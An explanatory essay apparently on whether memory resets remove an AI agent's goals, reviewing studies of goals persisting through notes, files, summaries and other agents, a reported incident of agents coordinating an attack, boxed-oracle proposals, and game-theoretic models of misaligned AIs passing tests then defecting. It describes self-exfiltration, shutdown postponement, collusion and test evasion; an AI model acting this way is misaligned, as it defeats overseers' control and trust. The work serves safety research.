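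The notes give the agent something like a goal, a general leaning towards speed or low cost that nobody asked it to apply at work. A goal redirects behaviour across many situations, and a note about a user's dislike of waiting led to worse settings even in a task the note had not been written for. In Llama-3.3-70B, biased notes also moved the internal values in the same direction as an explicit instruction to favour the bias. This leaning is limited, because the agent still carries out the user's task and changes only how it does so. The comparison was with runs that had no notes, so the memory view is right in this case that deleting the notes removes the leaning.

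In the memory-erasure experiment by Cloos and colleagues, one island agent went from six towers to two after losing its notes on making new blocks. This drop could be misread as the agent losing its aim to build towers.

The count of two towers suggests that the agent still pursued its goal after its notes were erased. Each tower had to be five blocks high, and the island starts with twelve blocks, enough for two towers. The agent was still building about as many towers as it could with the blocks it had, but it had lost the skill to make more. Both the edited and unedited agents were told to build towers in the first message of the session. The goal was never in the notes, so erasing them couldn't remove it.

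Another agent also kept trying to do what it had been asked after the researchers erased its notes about throwing a block in the middle of a jump. Its task was to land a block on the island's highest point, which took it 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds. On a different task, getting as many objects as possible onto the same point, it did better than before the erasure, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them.

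An experimenter could use the same method to look for a stored goal. The agent that drew a new figure every session is a good candidate, since nobody had assigned it that task. The experimenter could delete all mention of drawing from its notes, start it with "Begin", and compare it with an unedited copy. If the unedited copy kept drawing but the edited one did something else, such as climbing hills, the drawing had depended on the notes.

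### The missing cells of the crossed test

For language models, the results so far fill only part of the grid that the crossed test needs:

| | Goal in the text | No goal in the text | Text opposes the trained aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, trained aims uncertain | Lasnier and colleagues, Arike and colleagues | Lasnier and colleagues, with a threat; Cloos and colleagues, with a description of the agent's character | Saebo and colleagues, with trained values inferred from behaviour |
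| Model with a known, deliberately trained aim | Not tested in these studies | Not tested in these studies | Not tested in these studies |

The bottom row matters most for resets, especially the middle cell. The mouse that ran to the corner, a small game-playing agent, belongs in that cell because it had a trained aim and no memory. An open question is whether a language model would also pursue a trained aim that its text doesn't mention. Arike and colleagues say they tested only goals given in the prompt, and they recommend studying goals acquired in training. They also mention earlier work in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values, although no prompt had told them to.

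Their study includes a small swap. They had GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, continue from transcripts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, and the other way round. GPT-4o mini did better with Sonnet's transcripts than with its own. Sonnet sometimes bought the wrong stocks after reading GPT-4o mini's transcripts, but never after reading its own. A large difference between the models remained. This resembles the outcome in which both stores contribute, though most of the individual differences were not statistically significant. Both models also had the same main goal in their instructions, so the swap gave each model the other's history of behaviour, not a different main goal.

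A full test would start with two copies of one language model. The first experiment should use a goal that an agent wouldn't work out from its task, such as preferring one of ten equally good office suppliers. This rules out the goal of staying switched on. The experimenter rewards copy A for choosing that supplier across many kinds of purchase and never mentions the preference in a prompt. Copy B gets the same amount of training, but its reward doesn't depend on the supplier. Both copies then run an office for a month and write their own notes.

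Let y(θ, m) be the share of purchases that go to the favoured supplier when an agent has parameters θ and memory m. The experimenter measures it for both sets of parameters, each with A's notes, B's notes and a blank file, in identical offices. An indifferent agent should choose the supplier about 10% of the time. Suppose that four of the six results are:

| | Blank file, m₀ | A's notes, m_A |
|---|---|---|
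| Copy A, θ_A | 30% | 80% |
| Copy B, θ_B | 10% | 20% |

With blank notes, A's parameters add 20 points to the rate for B. With B's parameters, A's notes add 10. If the two contributions were independent, together they would add 30 points, but the actual increase is 70. The remaining 40 come from the combination:

y(θ_A, m_A) − y(θ_A, m₀) − y(θ_B, m_A) + y(θ_B, m₀) = 80 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 40

In this example, a reset reduces how often copy A chooses the supplier from 80% to 30%. An administrator would see a large improvement, but the agent would still choose the supplier at three times the 10% rate of an indifferent agent. Distinguishing 30% from 10% with reasonable confidence takes about 60 independent runs per cell, and Lasnier and colleagues' test had 25.

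The purchases should include items that neither copy bought in training, so that a narrow habit isn't mistaken for a goal. In some runs, the experimenter should also raise the favoured supplier's prices and make sure the agent knows. If the agent still buys from that supplier, it has a preference that its task can't explain. The same design can then test whether an agent prefers to stay on when an equally capable successor is ready to take over and there are no threatening emails.

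The last step is to leave copy A running after the reset. Its parameters produce the 30% rate on the first day without the notes. If the rate climbs back towards 80% as A writes new notes, and copy B's rate doesn't climb from the same blank file, then A's parameters are causing it to rebuild the memory that the reset removed.

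## Can a goal survive a reset outside the agent's memory?

A goal can return after a reset even if the parameters contain no trace of it, because the agent may have written it down somewhere the reset doesn't reach. Suppose the office agent's preference for staying on began as a remark in its notes, and the agent copied that remark into a handover document on the shared drive. If the administrator then empties the notes, the agent will still read that it should keep the server running when it next opens the document to see which invoices are outstanding.

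The reset has replaced m with m₀, but the document reaches the agent through its observations, o. The shared drive is only one of the places a reset can miss:

| Where the text remains | How it gets back to the agent | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files, calendars, scheduled jobs | The agent comes across them while working | Restoring the surroundings, or finding and deleting the text |
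| Summaries of deleted notes | The software loads them as memory | Deleting the summaries or rebuilding them from cleaned notes |
| Other agents | They send messages or write to a store that both can read | Resetting all the agents and clearing the store |
| People | Somebody pastes saved text into a new session | Asking that person to delete it |
| Training data for later models | A new model learns from it | Filtering the data before training |

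A copy in one of these places brings the goal back only if a later session reads it and acts on it. The agent might never open the handover document, or it might read the remark and ignore it.

### Passing a goal to the next session

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, measured how often an agent in one session can get an agent in another to carry out its goal. They built 20 scenarios, each with two sessions. In the first session, a system prompt gave the agent a goal its operator would not have wanted, but the agent could not achieve it yet, for example because it lacked a permission. In the second, a fresh agent with an ordinary system prompt worked on an unrelated task, and the unwanted action was now possible. The two sessions shared only a persistent memory, which the software loaded at the start of each.

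The goals included copying the model's own weights to a machine outside the company, deleting the only off-site backup, and rewriting a user's email before sending it. The researchers counted a goal as spread only if the first agent wrote it to memory and the second agent carried it out. Each goal corresponded to one tool call, so they could check the outcome without making judgement calls.

The experiment covered eleven models, with eight runs for each combination of model and scenario. The provider's safety filters blocked Claude Fable 5 in 15 of the 20 scenarios, so the overall rates cover only the other ten models. Some prompts stated the unwanted goal explicitly. Others described only what the agent valued, so the model had to infer the goal and think of passing it on.

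| How often the goal spread | Explicit goal | Values only |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 58% | 18% |
| Harmful goals | 48% | 14% |
| Undesirable goals | 68% | 22% |
| Model with the lowest rate | 21% (Claude Opus 5) | 4% (Mistral Medium) |
| Model with the highest rate | 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

In the control runs, the first agent also had an ordinary system prompt, and neither agent ever pursued the unwanted goal. In one scenario, a bank customer's move abroad had triggered a fraud alert on her account. After a first session with either kind of misaligned prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro froze her account and reported her for fraud in seven of eight runs. In the controls, it cleared the alert instead. The second agent had the same parameters, instructions and task each time, so the difference must have come from what it found in memory.

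### What remained without the memory

In those runs, the context disappeared between sessions but the notes survived. A full memory reset would have erased the notes too. In a variation closer to that situation, the researchers removed the memory tools and all mention of memory, but let the agents' files persist between sessions. On a matched set of 156 combinations of model and scenario, the goal spread in 71% of runs with the memory tools and in 11% without them.

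The drop happened mostly because the second agent didn't find the text. The first agent still wrote the goal down in 74% of sessions, now in an ordinary file. But the software didn't load files automatically, so the second agent had to come across the right one while doing something else. For the average model, the first agent wrote the goal to a file in about 13 of the 20 scenarios, the second agent opened that file in about 6, and it took the unwanted action in about 4 of those. Each step counts if it occurred in at least one of a scenario's eight runs.

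The models varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on goals in 15 scenarios with memory and in none without it. Gemini 3.6 Flash, without memory, still passed them on in all but one of the scenarios where it had done so with memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the goal to a file in all 20 scenarios but acted on it in only six.

The 11% figure could be too high for the office agent. The agents in the experiment had nowhere else to store a goal, but the office agent has a notes file and might never copy its aim anywhere else, in which case emptying the notes would remove the only copy. The figure could also be too low, because the experiment allowed only one later session. A handover document can stay on a shared drive for months, so even a small chance each morning that the agent acts on the remark would add up.

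### What the second agent took over

The goals in this experiment all started as text in a system prompt. The results therefore show that a model can pick up a goal from text without being trained to hold it, as the memory view predicts. They don't show whether a goal that came from training would spread in the same way, and Das and colleagues don't claim that it would.

The researchers searched automatically for prompts that would make the goal spread, separately for each model and scenario, so the rates also don't estimate how often it spreads in ordinary use. A low rate for one model may mean that its training made it resistant, or only that the search didn't find a prompt that worked on it.

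In another variation, part of the crossed test, one model wrote the notes and a different model read them. For half of the pairs tested, the goal was at least as effective after the change of model as before. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its own notes about copying its weights to an outside machine, it carried out the goal in one of eight runs. With notes from GPT-5 Mini, a weaker model, it did so in five of eight. In most cases like this, the stronger model almost always acted on a goal that the researchers had put directly into its memory, so the main obstacle had been its own reluctance or failure to write the goal down. A firm that replaces a misbehaving model but keeps the old notes could therefore give the new model a goal it would not have recorded for itself.

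It is less clear whether the second agent acquired a goal or only followed an instruction. The researchers checked whether it waited for a suitable opportunity. It attempted the unwanted action in 72% of runs where it had the opportunity, but also in 32% of runs where it didn't, for instance because it still lacked the necessary permission. An agent that cared about the outcome would have had reason to wait. The test also measured only one action per scenario, which is too few to distinguish a goal from an instruction.

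### Which inherited goals an agent rejects

The lower rate for harmful goals suggests that a model's training affects which goals get passed on through memory. If the first agents had recorded every goal and the second agents had followed whatever they read, harmful and harmless goals would have spread equally. The first agents may have declined to write harmful goals down, or the second agents may have declined to follow them.

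"Harmful" goals are wrong on their face, while "undesirable" ones are wrong because of the circumstances, so the labels don't measure how much damage an action does. Refusing a doctor's verified request for an unconscious patient's records counts as undesirable, yet the researchers rated its consequences as worse than those of several harmful goals, such as secretly mining cryptocurrency on idle machines. The filter therefore seems to respond to how obviously wrong an action is. The office agent's advice to keep a server running until the invoices are paid would probably not trigger it.

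Repeated exposure gave the models more chances to notice a problem. The researchers inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the second. These sessions could add notes but not delete any. After every ten sessions, they tested whether a new agent would still carry out the goal. They did this for ten combinations of model and scenario, eight of which had intervening work that was likely to add notes.

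In five of those eight, the goal was about as effective after 100 sessions as a goal the researchers had planted themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 each kept acting on one almost every time, although their memories had grown by about 58 kilobytes of other material. The other three goals, the most harmful in this part of the study, lost their effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified one as hostile in the eleventh session and added a warning for later sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned another in the first session. GPT-5 Mini never explicitly rejected the third, but acted on it less often as other notes accumulated.

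This part of the study used only one model per scenario, so it can't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the model. It does show that time and unrelated work are not dependable substitutes for deletion. Having another model screen the notes before they were stored reduced the spread of goals but did not stop it.

### Summaries of deleted notes

Memory systems often condense old notes into summaries, which can leave a second copy of the notes' contents. A full memory reset erases the summaries too, by definition, but a product's delete command may remove only the original notes.

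Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested this with made-up secret codes. They inserted the codes into long chat histories and had the software summarise the chats. Then they deleted the codes in several ways and questioned the agent to see whether it could still produce them. There were about 5.6 billion possible codes, so an agent that gave the right one had almost certainly found it in memory.

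When the software deleted only the original messages, the code was still recoverable from the summaries in about 20% of cases. That was no better than deleting nothing. In most of the other cases, the summary had already dropped the code, so the agent's failure to produce it owed nothing to the deletion. Three other methods reduced the figure to zero:

- writing new summaries from the cleaned messages
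- removing the code from the summaries and discarding any that were then empty
- replacing the code with a marker

The deletion test used only 50 chat histories, and a code is very different from a goal. A good summary is more likely to keep what the agent is trying to achieve than a random string of letters and digits, so a goal might survive more than 20% of the time. A summary can also reword a goal. Chen's team checked only for exact copies, so their result of zero is weaker evidence about anything that can be paraphrased.

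An administrator who deletes a single item from a running session may not remove all of its effects. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, studied the internal values that a model stores as it reads a conversation. Ramesh modified a small open model, Gemma 3, so that software could find the values for one exchange and exclude them. In one example, a user who has talked about three bicycles mentions buying a fourth and later asks the assistant to forget that update. The software can exclude the values for the update, but it keeps the values for later parts of the conversation, which the model may have computed using the update.

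Ramesh therefore compared two procedures. One built the memory from the whole conversation and then removed an exchange, while the other removed the exchange first and built the memory from what was left. The resulting memories differed, and for some records an attacker could tell the edited memory from one that had never contained the information. The main tests used only eight short records, and Ramesh works for the company that developed the method. Still, the office agent's administrator can avoid the problem by closing the session and starting again from clean text, because nothing computed with the old remark in context is left.

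Agents also write summaries mid-session, when the context gets too long to keep in full. Das and colleagues cite September 2026 reports by OpenAI that its models had put unauthorised instructions into such summaries. They also cite an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which unwanted goals persisted through several rounds of summarising. An administrator who restarts an agent from its latest summary, to avoid repeating work, could therefore bring back an unwanted goal.

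### Separate runs that read each other's notes

The largest documented case of agents leaving text for one another occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave messages on a shared internal service. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

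Ending one of these runs would not have removed its messages, which the others could still read. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to a later run on the same task, and that run became a coordinator for hundreds of others. METR, which evaluates AI models, looked at 30 randomly chosen runs and found that nine had received assignments from this coordinator, some through other agents.

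OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four patterns behind the incident, though much of what the agents exchanged was information about a shared problem rather than goals. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. One had decided against running code on a real company's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Others read the board and refused to join, so reading the messages didn't by itself determine what an agent would do.

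The incident also accidentally tested the effect of clearing an external store. On 5 July, OpenAI took the shared service offline after an outage, and rebuilding it erased the message board that agents had been using since May. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a different way to leave messages and started a new board.

OpenAI's technical report offers an explanation. During earlier training, agents had sometimes written notes into shared systems, often as external memory. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they could use the same place to collaborate. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and its serious forms, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, became more common over one training run. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the first board existed, and clearing the board's messages could not remove what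 the model had learned about leaving them.

The tasks could also have led the agents to bring the board back without any such habit. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with a task it can't solve has a reason to look for help each time it starts, just as the office agent can work out every morning that staying on would help with the invoices. The available evidence isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI but didn't examine the earlier training, so the account of what the model learned there comes only from OpenAI.

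In follow-up tests, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and software of its public product. So the behavior also depended strongly on the text and software around the models, whatever their parameters contributed.

### People who carry text between chats

An employee at the firm might save a copy of the office agent's notes before the nightly reset and paste it back in the morning to avoid explaining the supplier list again. This would also restore the remark about the server, even though neither the agent nor the employee had tried to preserve it.

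Some people preserve an AI character on purpose. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes a pattern that became common in spring 2025, based on a search of hundreds, possibly thousands, of online accounts, mostly on Reddit. Users reported that a persona had "awakened" in ChatGPT and began posting long texts on its behalf. Some shared what Lopez calls "seeds", short prompts for producing similar personas in other people's chats. Others kept "spores", collections of text that define one persona, so they could restore it in a new chat or move it to another company's model.

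Deleting a chat, or everything ChatGPT has stored about a user, doesn't affect a file on that user's computer. The timing also suggests that ChatGPT's own memory wasn't essential, because reports rose sharply at the start of April 2025, before ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats on 10 April. But users credited that feature with helping, and Lopez acknowledges that OpenAI may have been testing it earlier.

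The model also made a difference, which fits the joint view. The vast majority of the cases started on ChatGPT 4o, although most large models could keep a persona going once a user had brought it over. When Lopez tried a few of the seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half produced a persona of the same general kind.

The evidence is limited, mainly to public posts by people who wanted to talk about their experience. Lopez found few transcripts of the chats. A Reddit post rarely shows whether a persona talked its user into copying it or the user was attached to it and wanted it back. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, points out that the discussion had been mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict. One possible prediction is Mallen's argument that influence-seeking values spread more easily, but testing it would require counting the personas that nobody saved.

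### From old text to new parameters

Many of the texts in Lopez's account had the stated purpose of getting into future models' training data. Nobody has shown that this worked. Even the thousands of documents in Juggins's experiment changed few of the model's decisions outside their topic, and scattered Reddit posts would make up a far smaller share of the training data.

But text can influence a model in less obvious ways. In a 2026 *Nature* paper cited by Das and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found that language models can transmit behavioural traits to other models through hidden signals in training data. If a trait can pass through text that doesn't mention it, searching the data for statements of a goal won't find every problem.

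OpenAI's message board is the better-documented example, because agents encountered one another's notes while training was still changing their parameters. The model seems to have learned a general habit of using shared systems to communicate, rather than the contents of any particular note. The office agent's supplier could cause something similar by training its next model on records of agents that were rewarded for consulting and following old handover documents. The new model might then look for such documents in every office it worked in. Deleting the remark about the server from one shared drive would not remove that habit, and the supplier would have to correct it through further training.

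## Do resets stop long-term plans?

A plan that takes longer than one session needs something to preserve it between sessions. Suppose the office agent tries to make itself hard to replace by spending a month moving the firm's records into a format that only it can read. If the administrator empties its memory every night, the agent starts each morning with no memory of the plan or of how much it has done. It might choose a different plan every day and finish none of them.

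### An oracle that forgets every answer

The case for resets is easiest to make for an oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discusses resetting an oracle after each question as a way to control it. Suppose an oracle could get people to build something dangerous by giving them four misleading answers in the right order. If it is reset after each answer, it can't tell how many it has already given, so it doesn't know which to give next.

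This depends on the questions not revealing how far a plan has progressed. The people asking remember the oracle's earlier answers, so if one of them writes "we have built the cooling unit you recommended", the oracle can infer that the plan has advanced. Bengio and colleagues' precautions for Scientist AI address the same problem.

The proposal also does little to prevent harm from a single answer. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, credits the proposal to the philosopher Toby Ord. He concludes that even an oracle limited to yes or no might in principle get a dangerous message out, though whether it could do so in practice is unclear.

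### A boxed agent with a short goal

A reset oracle may want something far in the future but can't remember what it has done about it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose the reverse. Their agent, BoMAI, remembers everything from every episode but cares only about reward in the current one. At step j of an episode with m steps, it chooses its actions to maximise

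V = E[rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁ | h]

where E is the expected value, each r is the reward at one step, and h is the agent's whole history. The sum stops at the end of the episode, although h goes back to the beginning of the agent's life.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who has to open the door to leave. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero before the door opens. The rewards the agent tries to maximize are therefore fixed before anything outside can change, so it would gain nothing by taking over the world.

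That reasoning is about how the room actually works, which the agent has to learn. It might come to believe that its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into having the cell altered once the operator has left the room. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the cell, this belief predicts the agent's experience as well as the correct one does.

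Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to simulate an episode. A harmless model can leave everything outside the room frozen until the door opens, but a model in which outside events affect the current reward has to simulate those events too. The safety proof assumes that this always takes extra memory, at least for models that are accurate enough. It also assumes that the models the agent considers include the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

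Under these assumptions, a severe enough memory penalty brings the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models as close to 1 as the designer likes. According to a separate theorem, the agent earns, in the limit, at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over for some episodes to show it what to do.

The safety theorem gives no date by which the agent "eventually" becomes harmless. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The evidence for the memory assumption is slight. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory, which the paper presents as a proof of concept.

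An agent with no goals outside the room can still mislead its operator. BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, even if they are wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider this a tolerable failure that people could fix by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal.

The office agent meets none of the conditions for the proof. It isn't sealed off from the outside world during a session, since it sends mail all day and gets replies before the session ends. Its task is also to have every invoice paid by the end of the month. A nightly reset limits its memory to one day but doesn't shorten that month-long goal.

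### A wall that keeps the record

An agent with no memory can finish a long project if it can tell from the work itself how much is done. For example, a builder that can lay one brick per session might follow a fixed rule of adding a brick if the wall has fewer than ten and stopping otherwise. The wall is finished after ten sessions. Resetting the builder every night makes no difference, because it has no memory to erase. If somebody knocks off three bricks, the builder needs three more sessions to finish.

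The wall serves as external memory, like the bit that Peshkin and colleagues gave their cart, but nobody had to provide it for that purpose. An agent can often tell that a project is unfinished by looking at it.

Resets can stop a plan when the next step depends on something the agent can't observe. Suppose a builder must let the mortar dry for a day before adding the fifth brick to a wall, and wet and dry mortar look the same. A builder with a memory waits for one session and then carries on. A builder without one, following a fixed rule, must do the same thing every time it finds four bricks. If the rule is to add a brick, it ruins the wall, and if the rule is to wait, it never finishes. Tossing a coin each morning would save the wall half the time. Yamin and colleagues' theorem covers this kind of case.

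Nightly resets therefore work best against plans whose progress the agent can't see in its surroundings. They would badly disrupt a plan to tell a manager three consistent lies over three weeks, unless the earlier lies were still in the mail archive. They would hardly affect the plan to convert the firm's records, because each morning the agent could see which files were still in the old format and convert a few more.

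The builder has no plan, since no session contains the thought of a ten-brick wall, and this limits what it can do. If the bricks run out, it has no reason to look for stones. But a more capable agent could have the goal of building a ten-brick wall, see that the wall has six bricks, and work out each morning that it should add another, or find a stone if there are no bricks. It would make a new plan every day, and each plan would continue the work of the last because they all started from the same goal and the same wall. This case is more realistic for a language model with a standing instruction and access to a shared drive.

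### Short memory and short training

Whether training produces the builder's rule depends on the length of a training episode, which determines which consequences of an action count towards its reward. The administrator controls a different boundary, the reset during use, which limits what the agent remembers.

For example, suppose the tenth brick earns a reward of 1, laying any brick carries a penalty of 0.05, and the builder never has a memory. If each training episode is one session, laying a brick earns 0.95 on a wall of nine but loses 0.05 on a shorter wall. If an episode covers ten sessions, starting from an empty wall and laying one brick per session earns 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

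| Training adds up reward over | What the builder does best to learn | An empty wall after ten sessions of use, with nightly resets |
|---|---|---|
| One session | Add a brick only if there are nine | Still empty |
| Ten sessions | Add a brick if there are fewer than ten | Finished |

Two agents whose memories are reset equally often can differ in whether they start long projects, because training may have rewarded only one of them for such work. Even if a firm resets its agent every hour, training may have rewarded that agent for work that takes a month.

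Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to learn new tasks quickly. In RL², a meta-reinforcement learning method that Duan and colleagues published in 2016, the agent plays several episodes of the same task in a row, such as several runs through one maze. Unusually, its hidden state carries over from one episode to the next, and the experimenters clear it only when they switch to a new task. Training adds up the reward from all the episodes on a task.

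An agent trained this way has a reason to explore during its first run, even if that makes the run slower, because it can use what it finds in later runs. An agent trained for reward on single runs has no such reason. If someone clears the RL² agent's hidden state after every run, the parameters that make it explore are still there, so it may explore the same maze again each time, even though it can no longer carry what it finds into later runs.

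Training on short episodes makes an agent less likely to learn to work towards distant outcomes, but doesn't rule it out. BoMAI pursues reward only within the current episode because its designers wrote that limit into its rule for choosing actions, whereas a trained network has whatever aim training happened to produce. Suppose the office agent's model earned reward for invoices paid within one session. The aims "invoices paid today" and "invoices paid" would have produced the same behaviour throughout training, much as keys and chests went together for Langosco's agent. In a real office, an agent with the second aim could prepare for next week.

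### When a longer process does the choosing

Developers often train models with one procedure and then use another to choose among them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the selection procedure can reward influence over the future even when the training procedure does not.

The paper's main example is a news recommender that scores well by predicting what users will click. It could get better at predicting, or it could change its users or drive some away until those who remain are easier to predict. A learner that gets credit only for its current prediction cannot discover that the second method raises its score. The incentive still exists, but the paper describes it as hidden from the learner.

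Krueger's team used population-based training as the outer procedure. It runs several learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the parameters of the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best fifth. Each interval covers many steps, so a learner can do well in the comparison because of something it did earlier.

One test was a small prediction problem. The learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now. If the other number usually varies widely, the expected error at the next step falls by much more than that.

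Under ordinary training, which adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, the learner passed the test by learning not to make this investment. The same learner often failed when population-based training was added. This outer procedure compared learners by their error on the last step of each interval, so it favoured those whose earlier guesses had made that step easier.

In another test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned more in the current round, but cooperating increased the reward in the next. The agent was meant to care only about the current round, and so always defect, but the outer procedure could lead it to cooperate with its future self. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also sometimes failed the tests, so setting an agent's interest in future reward to zero is not always enough to make it short-sighted.

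Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. With population-based training, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further, and the user base changed more for the same level of accuracy. They built the simulation so that recommendations would affect users, so the result shows that population-based training can increase such effects, but it doesn't measure how large they are on a real news site.

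The office agent's supplier could make the same mistake without training anything for longer than a day. Suppose it tries ten versions of the agent in similar offices for a month, resets them all every night, and keeps the version that paid the most invoices that month. A version that postpones any shutdown it finds on the calendar will lose fewer working days than the others. It gets no reward on the day it postpones a shutdown, and it has forgotten doing so by the next morning, but the supplier chooses based on the whole month's total.

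As a remedy, the paper proposes context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. With swapping, a learner that guesses high makes the next step easier for the next learner in that copy and gains nothing itself. This works if the copies don't affect each other and there are more learners than steps between comparisons, so that no learner returns to a copy it made easier before the next comparison.

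Context swapping solved the problem in both small tests but did not work well in the news simulation. To use it, the supplier would move each version to a different office every night. A version that postponed a shutdown in one office would then mostly raise its competitors' scores rather than its own.

### Forgetting as a way to test an agent

Developers can also use resets before release to make safety tests more informative. An agent with harmful goals that remembers its tests can keep track of them, behave well in each one, and misbehave once it is in use. If it can't remember earlier tests and can't tell a test from real use, it has to treat every situation as possibly either one.

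Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model this as a game between a developer and an AI that is either aligned or misaligned. The developer tests the AI on copies of the real task, then decides whether to deploy it. Because every test and the real task look the same to the AI, it can only choose one probability of defecting and use it every time.

A simplified case, offered only as an illustration, shows what this does. Suppose a misaligned AI gets 1 if it complies in deployment, 3 if it defects there, and 0 if it defects in any of n tests, since the developer then never deploys it. If it defects with probability q each time, its chance of passing every test is (1 − q)ⁿ. Once deployed, it expects (1 − q) × 1 + q × 3, which is 1 + 2q. It therefore chooses q to maximise

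(1 − q)ⁿ (1 + 2q)

With no tests, this is largest at q = 1. With one test, it is 1 + q − 2q², which is largest at q = 1/4. With two tests, raising q lowers the chance of passing by more than it adds to the gain from defecting, so q = 0 is best.

| Tests | Chance of defecting each time, without memory | Expected payoff without memory | Payoff if it remembers and can count the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
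| None | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One | 1/4 | 1.125 | 3 |
| Two | 0 | 1 | 3 |

With one test, the developer catches the AI in 4 cases out of 16. In 9 cases the AI passes the test and then complies, and in the other 3 it passes and then defects. With two tests it never defects, although its aims haven't changed. An AI that has a memory and knows how many tests there are complies in all of them and then defects, so testing it achieves nothing.

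The two-test result is so clean because this AI would rather be deployed and comply than not be deployed. Chen and colleagues mostly analyse a more hostile AI that loses 1 by complying in deployment, gains R by defecting there, and gets 0 if the developer keeps it out. If the developer deploys only after N perfect tests, the AI's best strategy is to comply each time with probability

N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

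With R = 1 and a single test, the AI complies, and so passes, 25% of the time. With three tests, it complies 37.5% of the time in each and passes all three about 5% of the time. With nine, it passes them all less than once in a thousand attempts. As the number of tests grows, the AI becomes more likely to comply in each one but less likely to pass them all, so the developer becomes almost certain to catch it.

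Sometimes a developer can do better still by deploying the AI, even knowing it may be misaligned. Suppose the developer gains G when the AI complies in deployment and loses 1 when it defects. If R is greater than 1/G, the developer can announce that it will deploy any AI that complies often enough in a long series of tests. A misaligned AI will then comply up to R/(R + 1) of the time, both in the tests and in deployment. With R = 3 and G = 2, it complies about three-quarters of the time, and the developer gains 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 = 1.25 on average.

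That arrangement works only if the developer can commit to the announced rule. If the AI expects the developer to reconsider after the tests, the best the developer can do is deploy the aligned AIs and reject the others. It can still do this provided the AI forgets.

Randomizing the number of tests can also keep an AI that remembers unsure whether a task is a test. Chen and colleagues show that this works as well as forgetting in the limit, but again only if the developer can commit itself in advance. At the last stage the draw allows, the AI knows that any further task must be real, so it defects. A developer that foresees this and isn't bound won't deploy at that stage unless it already trusted the AI before any testing. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier stage, back to the first, so the developer learns nothing from the tests.

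All of this assumes that the misaligned AI's aims survive a reset, as the policy view holds, and that the AI cares about more than the current session. The only reason to comply in a test is to get deployed later. An agent like BoMAI, which cares only about the current episode, would have no reason to hide anything, and a single test could expose it.

The theorems also assume that the AI finds its best strategy. That takes only a little calculus when there is one repeated choice, as here. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that the general problem for forgetful agents is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They tried a commercial solver, which failed on all but tiny examples. A real AI in a complicated test might therefore defect more or less often than the theory predicts.

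### Recognising a test

An agent can still notice that its current task is a test after its memory is wiped. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in some diesel cars detected when the car was being tested, without needing any memory of earlier tests.

In the simplified case, an AI that always recognises a test complies in every test and defects in deployment, so its payoff goes back to 3 however many tests there are. Suppose instead that it recognises deployment for certain one time in five, and otherwise can't tell. With two tests, its best strategy is to comply when unsure and defect when it knows the task is real. It then passes every test but still defects in a fifth of deployments, and adding more tests wouldn't lower that figure.

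The more hostile AI is easier to catch, because complying when it is unsure lowers its payoff. With R = 1, suppose it recognises deployment with probability d. If it defects only when it recognises deployment and complies otherwise, its expected payoff is d − (1 − d), which is positive only if d is more than a half. In that case, it can pass every test and still expect a positive payoff. If d is less than a half, it has to risk defecting sometimes when it is unsure, and enough tests will catch it.

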